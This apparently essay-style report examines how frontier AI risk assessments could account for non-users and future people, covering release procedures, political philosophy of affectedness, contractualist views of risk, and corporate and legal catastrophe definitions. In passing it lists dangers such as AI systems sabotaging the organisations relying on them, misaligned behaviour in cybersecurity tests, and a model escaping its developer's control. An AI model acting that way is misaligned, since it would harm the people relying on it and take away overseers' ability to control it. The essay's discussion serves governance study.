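# Representing non-users and future people in frontier AI risk assessment

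## How frontier AI risk is assessed, and where absent people could be heard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a laboratory experiment, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. In a risk assessment before release, the developer identifies the harms the model could cause, estimates their likelihood and severity, and judges whether they are acceptable. These assessments focus mostly on catastrophes, such as someone starting an epidemic with the model's help.

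An epidemic would reach beyond the developer's customers to non-users, meaning anyone, at home or abroad, whom a model may affect but who does not use it. If it were bad enough, it would also change the lives of future people, those not yet born when the developer made its decision. Neither group takes part in that decision. Some political philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (the all-affected principle), but a company cannot poll the whole world before each release, let alone people not yet born. If these people are to have any influence, someone or something has to represent them at a definite step in the process.

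### One release decision, step by step

Industries that have managed dangerous products for decades follow a fairly settled procedure, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies to AI. The developer first plans the process by setting its scope and deciding how much risk is too much. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, and compares the results with the limits it set. If the risk is too high, the developer adds protections and evaluates again. It can release the model once the risk is acceptable.

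Anthropic, a US developer, went through these steps for a model it released in two versions on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Fable 5.1 was the most capable publicly available model at the time "by a healthy margin", according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

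The planning was mostly in place beforehand, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. It covers four dangers:

- a model that helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- a model that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones
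- AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them
- AI that automates research so fast that it threatens international security

Each danger has a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protections.

To identify risks, a developer works out how each danger could come about. Engineers in other fields have structured methods for this. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process, asking what would happen if the flow stopped, rose or fell. AI developers have mostly started from what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers pay less systematic attention to the setting in which people will use it.

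Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, explains that the company ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the experts needed to make a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and METR, an outside evaluator, reached findings consistent with this. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

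On a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart and its targets were simulated rather than human. The targets of a real influence campaign would mostly be people who had never used the product.

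To reduce risk, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used on the previous Fable model. It also set its cybersecurity filters with a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Then it released both versions. The outsiders it describes as informing the launch decision are expert evaluators.

### Five points where other people's interests could enter

Absent people could first be heard when the list of harms is drawn up, since nobody measures a harm that is missing from it. Some AI standards already call for a broad list of affected people. One standard, described by Ziosi and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car and lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside the driver. Such a list is much harder to write for a model with no fixed use.

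Outside comment can change the list of risks, though. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) began *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* with a draft that covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. They added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption after a workshop, written feedback and new policy drafts from the EU. These harms are largely diffuse, meaning that they are spread thinly over many people or many years, with no single identifiable incident. The workshop participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government, so the discussion was still among specialists.

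Safety engineers combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so somebody must next choose a unit for severity. For new biological weapons, Anthropic uses events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives one example format, a grid of probability against damage in euros. A euro scale is convenient, but it records a smaller loss when a cyberattack shuts hospitals in a poor country than in a rich one, even if more patients die there. A scale that stops counting harm after five years leaves out nearly everyone born later.

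Risk tolerance is the most risk a decision-maker will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level and companies must show that they meet it. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Someone living near a reactor has no say in its engineering but can vote for the government that oversees the regulator. That vote gives them little influence, and it gives none to people across the border or to future generations.

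Frontier developers mostly set their own limits and define them as capability thresholds rather than probabilities of harm. Raman and colleagues recommend setting these limits through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders.

The choice of baseline also matters. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to existing risk, including that from competitors' models. There is a case for this, because if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, holding back one more model may prevent little. But every release can add a small amount to a rising baseline, and non-users are exposed to the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which that total climbs without anyone detecting it.

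The fourth point is the release decision. At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases based on the risk assessment. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a wider report on the risks of all its public models. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, are told afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk. If there is an outside review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive weeks after the executives have decided. Anthropic has said it will try to move this review earlier.

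Review after release is the last stage, but it can still matter because a developer can tighten safeguards or withdraw a model. Its value depends largely on the evidence available. Ziosi and colleagues describe three sources: data on where companies have built the model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of incidents and wider impacts. The first two concern customers, so non-users can appear only in the incident reports, which are mostly voluntary and favour cases that caught the public's attention. Slow harms are even harder to detect, since developers test many safeguards on short conversations.

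### The consultation step

*Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization for organisations of any kind, recommends communication and consultation with stakeholders "within and throughout all steps" of the risk management process. Stakeholders include anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected. Communication means sharing information, and consultation means getting feedback that is expected to help shape the decision. Stakeholders' views should also inform the criteria by which the organisation judges risk, which for an AI developer would include its risk tolerance.

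In principle, then, affected people could be heard at all five points. But the guideline is not binding, and it refers to "appropriate" stakeholders, which leaves the organisation to decide who they are. ISS's *risk communication and consultation*, an English definition published by Serbia's standards body for use in information security, also defines consultation as affecting a decision "through influence rather than power", not as joint decision-making. A developer could therefore consult very widely and still release the model over everyone's objections. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in draft and will replace the 2018 text.

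Ziosi and colleagues built their review of frontier AI on the structure of ISO 31000 but left out the consultation step, along with monitoring and reporting, "to keep the scope manageable". They may add it in a later version. The omission doesn't show that they consider consultation unimportant, since under planning they list as an open problem how developers can engage affected people in ways that lead to concrete action. They class this problem as a failure to carry out something already agreed rather than as a scientific dispute. Still, the review has a section on each kind of technical safeguard and none on how a developer would consult the people at risk.

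### Four kinds of proxy

A developer with enough money and patience could consult non-users on the other side of the world, but not someone who will be born in 2090. Future people can only be represented by a proxy, which is a person, body, procedure or number that stands in for people who cannot take part in a decision.

The least visible kind of representation is a number in a calculation. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including damage decades from now. An official who includes it in a cost-benefit analysis takes future people into account without meeting anyone who represents them. In a decision about a frontier model, a similar number would belong in the severity scale or the risk tolerance.

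An office, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, is a person or body with a continuing duty to look after other people's interests. It can read documents, ask questions and object, as far as the law or the organisation's rules allow.

A court claimant brings a legal case that also affects other people's interests, as young people have done over climate change. The claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. With standing, the claimant can make a government or company respond in court, though usually only after it has acted.

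The remaining kind is a group of living people who are consulted or asked to speak for others. Unlike a number, a group can explain its reasons and change its mind. It may be a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to reflect a population and who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, or it may be a few dozen volunteers asked to argue as if they lived in 2060.

These arrangements differ so much that comparing them takes a common set of questions. Six are enough:

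1. Whom does the proxy stand for? Non-users today, people in other countries and future people may want different things, so a proxy for one group can leave the others as absent as before.
2. Where does the knowledge of their interests come from? People who are not there cannot correct a mistake about what they need.
3. Is the proxy independent of the decision-maker? In many AI audits described as external, Ziosi and colleagues report, the developer chose and paid the assessor and set the scope, and anyone working on those terms has a reason to go easy.
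4. Does the information arrive before the decision? It is much easier to change a plan than to reverse a release that customers already depend on.
5. What power does the proxy have? A decision-maker can set advice aside at no cost, but not a veto or a court order.
6. Does it last? Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the interests of future people run for much longer than any company's current rules.

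## Who counts as affected by a catastrophic risk

Choosing a proxy requires knowing whom it should represent. Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who is owed a say, with very different implications for non-users.

### Affected by a decision, or bound by its rules

Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl stated it as a rule for governments, and later writers have applied it to companies, charities and individuals. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, so under the principle people in all of them should have a say. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position because it is a private company in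 one country whose mistakes could kill people in any other.

The all-subjected principle is narrower and gives a say only to people who are subject to an authority's rules, because a government that can force people to obey owes them a justification for that power. A developer's rules bind only its staff and the users who accept its terms. Under this principle, a farmer abroad who has never heard of the model has no claim to a say in the company's decisions, even if the model could help start the epidemic that kills him. His claim is against his own government, which may have no authority over the company.

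This principle does include some foreigners. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, notes that states claim the right to prosecute people anywhere in the world for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so under this principle people everywhere should have a vote on those laws. But the principle still covers only people who are subject to a law, and an epidemic can spread far beyond them.

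### Why "possibly affected" could mean everyone

Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule available, but he saw that it could lead to odd conclusions. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

Goodin (2011) accepts that kind of result in *Democratically Binding*. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on the options under discussion and therefore on who chose them. If a developer considers only whether to release a model this month or next, it has already ignored people who would have been safer with no release at all. Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which for almost every decision means nearly everyone in the world. He adds that including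 too many people does little damage, since those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

This argument leads logically to a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything. Goodin concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers. He later makes a more modest proposal for a higher tier of government that deals only with cross-border matters and gives everyone affected a vote.

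If everyone counts equally, though, a developer can't use the all-affected principle to decide whose views matter most. One response is to weight each person's say by what they have at stake. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one person and is slightly unwelcome to the other two. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail and everyone loses what they care about most, but if votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass. Angell and Huseby think weighting votes gives people more control over their own lives, which they take to be the point of the principle.

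Stakes are hard to measure because, as Goodin notes, people who are asked how much they have at stake will exaggerate to gain more votes. He would rather give everyone one vote on a wide range of matters and let the differences in stakes even out, but they can't even out in a single decision about a single model.

Another reply separates having one's interests counted from having a vote. Fung and Gray describe a weaker form of influence in which the law obliges decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Two contributors to the book their essay introduces also doubt that being affected should bring a vote. Laura Valentini argues that almost every political decision should take affected interests into account, but that this does not settle who should make the decision. Anna Stilz points out that a vote can be poor protection, since a minority may lose every time. Someone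 whom a release might kill could reasonably prefer a firm limit on that risk over one vote among eight billion, but she would still want to know how the developer had weighed her life against the benefits to other people.

### One release and 8 billion people

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 billion of the world's 8 billion people use a model, and that releasing it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1 billion people chosen at random from the world's population. The expected number of deaths is 1 billion divided by 1,000, or 1 million. Each person's risk is 1/1,000 × 1/8, or 1 in 8,000. Users are an eighth of the population, so about seven in eight victims would be non-users.

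A developer could add up everyone's expected gains and losses and release the model if the total is positive. Many philosophers distrust such sums because they allow enough small benefits to outweigh a death. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a runaway train heading for an unconscious man. Stopping the train would make the passengers slightly late, but it seems wrong to let him die however many passengers there are.

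Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, does not add up harms across people. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person individually, so whether it is right depends on the strongest individual objection. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's objection to a risky action is based on the chance of harm she faces beforehand or on the harm that somebody ends up suffering.

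Johann Frick defends the prior-chance view, also called *ex ante* contractualism. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are worth 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick would choose the second, as would a parent who thought only about her own child.

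If everyone has forty years left to live, a 1 in 8,000 chance of being killed by the release is an average loss of just under two days. If the release also brings everyone a benefit worth a week of life, perhaps through better medicines, each person gains about five days on average, so the release is acceptable on the prior-chance view.

The outcome view, or *ex post* contractualism, is based on the objections of the people who would lose. Someone may die in the catastrophe, and that person's objection counts even though nobody yet knows who it will be. In the version Curran describes, the objection is weighted by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm. Here that chance is 1 in 1,000, because all the deaths come from one event. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing forty years is an average loss of about fifteen days, which is more than the week gained, so the release is unacceptable on the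 outcome view. Satisfying both views would take a larger benefit, such as a month of life for everyone.

Rüger's case against the prior-chance view involves 26 hostages in glass boxes. A bystander must choose between firing one shot, which will kill the person in the only weak box, and firing 25 shots, which will permanently but mildly disfigure everyone else. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that she should spare that person's life. If the boxes are opaque, the single shot gives each hostage only a 1 in 26 chance of dying and slightly better prospects overall, so the prior-chance view recommends it. Rüger cannot see why hiding the victim's identity should make this difference. The release likewise looks good for everyone partly because nobody knows who would die.

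Neither view is safe to use alone for a catastrophe. Suppose the model would certainly save one known patient who would otherwise die. Her claim is 8,000 times as strong as anyone's objection on the prior-chance view and 1,000 times as strong on the outcome view. If weaker objections can never combine to outweigh a stronger claim, both views favor saving her, even though the expected result is a million deaths.

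Frick accepts that his view has limits. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on safety work that would save two of his 100 colleagues on average. If there were 1,000 colleagues and the work would save about 20, he thinks other principles must also count, such as concern for overall well-being. Tomi Francis goes further and argues that preventing a small risk to very many people should sometimes take priority over preventing the same harm to a few for certain. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

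### What consent could mean

A user who accepts the terms of use might be said to consent to her own risk, but she cannot consent for anyone else. Even if every user agreed, their consent would cover only 125,000 of the million expected deaths, and non-users cannot escape the risk by avoiding the product. The developer also could not require everyone's actual agreement before release, because one refusal among 8 billion people would block even a model likely to save many lives.

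Contractualists ask instead what people would have reason to accept. On the prior-chance view, a gamble is acceptable if, for each person, a guardian who cared only about that person would take it on their behalf. But imagined consent does not justify a gamble in the way that actual permission does. Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that if an arrangement is fair, the claim that people would have agreed to it adds nothing of substance.

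The imagined agreement also depends on accurate estimates. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, each person loses about eighteen days on average, and the guardians should refuse. Developers usually make these estimates themselves, so non-users may gain more from the power to challenge them than from a formal request for consent.

### The same loss, spread thinly

Diffuse harms can have the same expected loss as the catastrophe. Suppose the model instead gives slightly bad medical guidance that spreads through health care worldwide, and each person has a separate 1 in 8,000 chance of dying from it over the next few decades. The expected number of deaths is still 1 million. Or suppose nobody dies, but everyone's life becomes worse by the equivalent of losing two days. The expected loss in each case is about 40 million years of life.

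| How the harm falls | Strongest objection, prior-chance view | Strongest objection, outcome view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 1 billion deaths in one event | about 2 days | about 15 days |
| About 1 million scattered deaths | about 2 days | about 40 years |
| No deaths, everyone slightly worse off | about 2 days | about 2 days |

The prior-chance view treats all three alike. The outcome view is far stricter about scattered deaths than about the catastrophe, because somebody is practically certain to die in that case. Taken literally, it would rule out many ordinary activities, such as flying, that are almost sure to kill someone eventually. Yet it gives as little weight to the two-day loss as the prior-chance view does, however many people suffer it. A proxy for people who face thin, widespread losses will therefore find it hard to make their case under either view unless small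 losses can be added together.

Victims of scattered harm may also be impossible to identify after the event, because nobody can tell which deaths the model caused. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that the prior-chance view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation. If the risk was in their interest when it was taken, it is hard to say what complaint they have under that view.

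### Three groups of future people

The deaths discussed so far are all of people alive today. The claims of future people depend on how the decision affects their existence.

Some future people will exist whatever the developer decides. For example, the decision to release a model does not affect the identity of a child conceived before the release and born three months after it. The release can still make that child's life better or worse than it would otherwise have been, so the reasoning about living people applies to the child too.

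Some future people will exist only if the decision goes a particular way. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so anything that affects when couples meet or conceive changes who is born. A model used by a billion people would alter many daily routines, and an epidemic would alter more. After a few generations, the population would probably consist of different people than it would have otherwise.

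There are also the people who would have lived if humanity had not gone extinct. Curran reports Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate that, on very conservative assumptions, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a decision that harms people who would not have existed without it. In one of his examples, a community buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for at least three centuries, which makes life somewhat better for the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They die at about 40, after lives that were worth living. If the community had chosen a safer policy, other people would have been born instead, so the choice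 seems to have made none of the victims worse off.

The non-identity problem applies directly to frontier models. Suppose someone uses one to make a pathogen that never dies out and still shortens lives in 2150. Without the release, different people would have been alive that year.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. If this is right, the principle does not require us to represent most future people.

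Rahul Kumar, another philosopher, has a contractualist reply that begins with a driver who speeds past a child learning to ride a bicycle. The driver doesn't hit her, but he has still wronged her by exposing her to a serious risk for no good reason. So a person can be wronged without being harmed.

Kumar then argues that risk is always general to some degree. A person's chance of dying on a motorway is calculated for drivers of a certain kind, not from everything that makes her unique. Similarly, a policy can put "people living in 2150" at risk before anyone knows who they will be. Whoever they are, they will have reason not to want to die at 40. If the present generation imposes that risk for a small gain, it ignores an objection that anyone in their position could make, and it wrongs the particular people who turn out to be in it.

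Future people might be glad to exist and willing to waive any complaint about an earlier decision. Kumar answers that their being glad would not make the decision permissible, and that they could still blame their predecessors for caring too little about whoever came later. He thinks it matters that the duty is owed to someone, because if duties to future people were owed to nobody in particular, duties to living people might seem to take priority.

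The reply works only for readers who accept that a choice can wrong a person without leaving her worse off. But it does give a proxy something definite to defend, the interests that anyone living in 2150 is likely to have, and the proxy doesn't need to know who those people will be.

### People who would never exist

Kumar's reply works only if somebody eventually occupies the position, and after an extinction nobody does. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* distinguishes positions that we know correspond to actual people from positions that may correspond to nobody. It gives priority to the former because only actual people can supply the reasons that contractualism needs. On this reasoning, a representative of people who never exist has no constituency and no complaint to pass on, because there is nobody to miss the life they would have had.

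Two arguments support considering future people even when the risk is extinction. First, the developer does not know when it makes its decision whether extinction will happen. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, a proxy for the people of 2150 very probably represents people who will exist, and it would be strange to exclude that proxy from the discussion that decides whether they will. Second, the loss of a vast number of good lives could be bad even if it wrongs nobody. Advocates of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should carry great weight in present decisions, generally argue this way. A calculation could represent that loss as a number, although a discount rate, which reduces the weight of future losses by a percentage each year, would shrink it.

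The second argument seems sounder, but it changes the proxy's job from passing on the wishes of people who want to be born to defending the value of a long human future. Living people have their own reasons to prevent extinction, since it would kill all of them. Whether possible people count matters most when a decision-maker compares extinction with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. Extinction is worse either way, but the difference is enormous if possible people count and much smaller otherwise.

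### Who may speak for the unborn

Representatives usually need to be accepted by the people they claim to represent, who can reject them if they do the job badly. Future generations can neither accept nor reject a representative, so Byskov and Hyams propose the weaker test of whether we could reasonably expect them to approve of the representative if they were able to. They compare this with medical consent, where a relative may decide for an unconscious patient but must consider what the patient would have chosen.

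Almost anyone could claim the approval of people who cannot answer, so Byskov and Hyams add two concrete criteria. A representative should know from experience what future people are likely to face and be motivated to represent them fairly. Because motivation is easy to fake, they rely on psychological research that links similar experiences to empathy, and empathy to a willingness to help. For climate policy, they conclude that the best representatives are people already being harmed by climate change.

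They consider the worry that such people would favour quick relief for themselves, perhaps paid for with debt that later generations would have to repay. They answer that the two groups' interests often coincide, because reducing inequality now also leaves later generations better able to cope. That is plausible for some policies, but it does not address cases where relief for today's victims and prevention compete for the same money.

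The criteria are harder to apply to frontier AI. We can learn something about floods in 2060 from a flood in 2026, but nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by an AI model. The nearest equivalents might be people who lost relatives in a pandemic, or patients whose hospital shut down after a cyberattack. They know what the harm would feel like, but may not know how a model could cause it. Byskov and Hyams allow expert advisers to supply scientific knowledge, and a representative on AI would need a lot of it.

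Accountability is a deeper problem. The unborn cannot dismiss a representative who misreads their interests, neglects them or uses their name to promote a cause of her own. Goodin thinks guardians can manage for the near future, because parents know their children and care about them. He doubts that this extends over centuries. If every family had two children, a person would have over a thousand descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin mistakenly says 256), and nobody could feel a parent's concern for each of them. He would have the law specify duties to the future and let a commissioner complain when the state breaks them. Living people could then check the commissioner's work against a written standard, but they would also have written that standard and could repeal it.

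### Do future people crowd out people harmed now?

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, objects to the weight that some people give to the far future. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermist calculations multiply even a small chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future lives, so discrimination, poor working conditions and other present harms always count for less. They add that this suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for what their products do today. To show where resources go, they cite $336 million in grants for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. The grants show that this research is well funded, but the money might not otherwise have gone to people harmed now.

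Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter but object to the arithmetic. Curran's work suggests a way to count future people without relying on that arithmetic. She imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten patients from certain death or halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill a country of 100 million people. Halving the risk saves 50 lives on average, but it lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 2 million. Theories that do not add up small claims favour the patients. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism for this kind of reason. Future people's claims can therefore count without automatically overriding everyone else's.

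This protects present people, but it leaves far-future people with very weak claims on both the prior-chance view and the outcome view. Curran's argument is about whom to help, however, and a developer that releases a dangerous model is creating a risk. Most people think endangering someone requires a much better reason than declining to help them.

Byskov and Hyams offer a more practical answer by separating the choice of a representative from the choice of a policy. A representative can represent future people alone, while the institution weighs her arguments against those of people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp's objection then becomes a reason to give people harmed by today's systems a voice in the same process. Catastrophic risk also concerns people alive today, not only those in the far future, since all of the million expected deaths in the release example are of people already living.

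## What company frameworks and AI laws count as a catastrophe

A developer's staff work from a written definition of catastrophe, whatever the developer thinks it owes to non-users and future people. The assessment can leave out a harm that falls outside that definition, however many people suffer it. Companies wrote some of these definitions and legislators wrote others, and they differ widely in how much harm they require and how that harm must come about.

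### How companies draw the line

OpenAI's 2025 framework counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's 2025 threshold was much lower, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it covered only weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, points out that OpenAI did not state what probability of severe harm it would accept, and that xAI did not set a risk tolerance for losing control of a model.

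A threshold set in dollars, like a severity scale in euros, gives more weight to rich victims. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each victim reaches $1 billion with a million victims, while one that takes $10 from each reaches it only with 100 million.

Other companies describe the harm instead of giving figures. Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened" or "severe".

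Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic covers the numerical definitions in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

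A company can change its benchmark after naming one. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons referred to damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current version lowers the required severity to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it also narrows the required capability. The model must now be able to replace scarce human experts, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a capable team. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi worries about looking only at that one route to a weapon. He also expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which he thinks defeats the purpose of setting thresholds in advance.

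### How three laws draw it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
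- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many cases. For example, if human hackers direct a model step by step while they shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die, the attack does not fit the second kind, because people were overseeing the model.

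The definition does not require the victims to be in California, so in principle deaths anywhere count equally. Enforcement is more local, since only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model below the computing threshold.

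New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act's definition close to California's, including the 50-person threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

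The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that arises from the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among these models, and it binds any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. This definition leaves more room for diffuse harm than the American ones do, but it is tied to the EU market. An epidemic that began in Brazil would count because it would soon reach Europe, but it is less clear whether a failed harvest or a rigged election there would.

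A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU rules. It names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but each writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

| Definition | Harm required | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
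| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No stated probability |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Most severe" harms, with no number | Four priority dangers |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | One incident, of three kinds |
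| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's, with a link to New York |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact, with no number | Impact on the EU market |

None of the three laws requires developers to ask the public how much risk developers may impose. In California, large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which they can do by describing a contract with a testing firm. Members of the public have a role only after a serious safety incident, which they can report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU code goes a little further by generally requiring tests by independent outside evaluators. It also mentions surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information, but developers can use literature reviews and expert interviews instead.

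Shareholders get much more information. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to tell investors what might go wrong. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

### Harm without an incident

Suppose that widespread use of a model raises everyone's annual risk of dying by 1 in 10 million, perhaps because doctors everywhere rely on slightly worse advice. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 expected deaths a year. Over ten years it comes to 8,000 expected deaths, about 160 times California's figure, without any incident occurring.

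Nobody would notice these deaths in the statistics either. About 60 million people die each year, so the model would account for roughly one death in 75,000. If the harm were spread evenly across the world's population, about four people would die each year in California, two in New York and 45 in the EU, and no regulator would have a cluster of cases to investigate.

Companies' own criteria can also exclude such harms. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A small rise in mortality is very hard to measure and not instantaneous. OpenAI could also call the rise remediable because the company can correct the model, though a correction would not help people who had already died.

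There are sensible reasons for a single-incident rule. A regulator can establish what happened in an explosion or an outbreak, but nobody could prove which 800 deaths the model had caused. Most widely used technologies probably add a tiny risk of this kind, and a law that treated each one as a catastrophe would be unworkable. The model may also save lives. If its good advice lowered everyone's yearly risk of death by 2 in 10 million and its bad advice raised it by 1 in 10 million, 800 fewer people would die each year. Leaving this harm out of a catastrophe law makes sense if another body, such as a medicines regulator, is responsible for it, but many countries where people use these models have no regulator able to do this.

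One alternative is to measure slow damage to society directly. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, describes a set of "Silicon Boundaries", the points beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. They cover areas including jobs, elections, financial stability, young people's mental health, and AI's energy and water use. He and Jakob Thomä have assessed Anthropic against them. This approach includes diffuse harm, but it is difficult to say how much of a national rise in anxiety or unemployment is due to one company's model.

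Thresholds have a different weakness when it comes to future people. California's definition classes any incident with more than 50 victims as a catastrophe, so an accident that kills 60 people is in the same category as human extinction. This matters if a developer can't prevent everything above the threshold and must choose which dangers to work on first, because the definition gives it no reason to put extinction ahead of the accident. Anthropic's plain-language definition does better here because it starts from existential threats.

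### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

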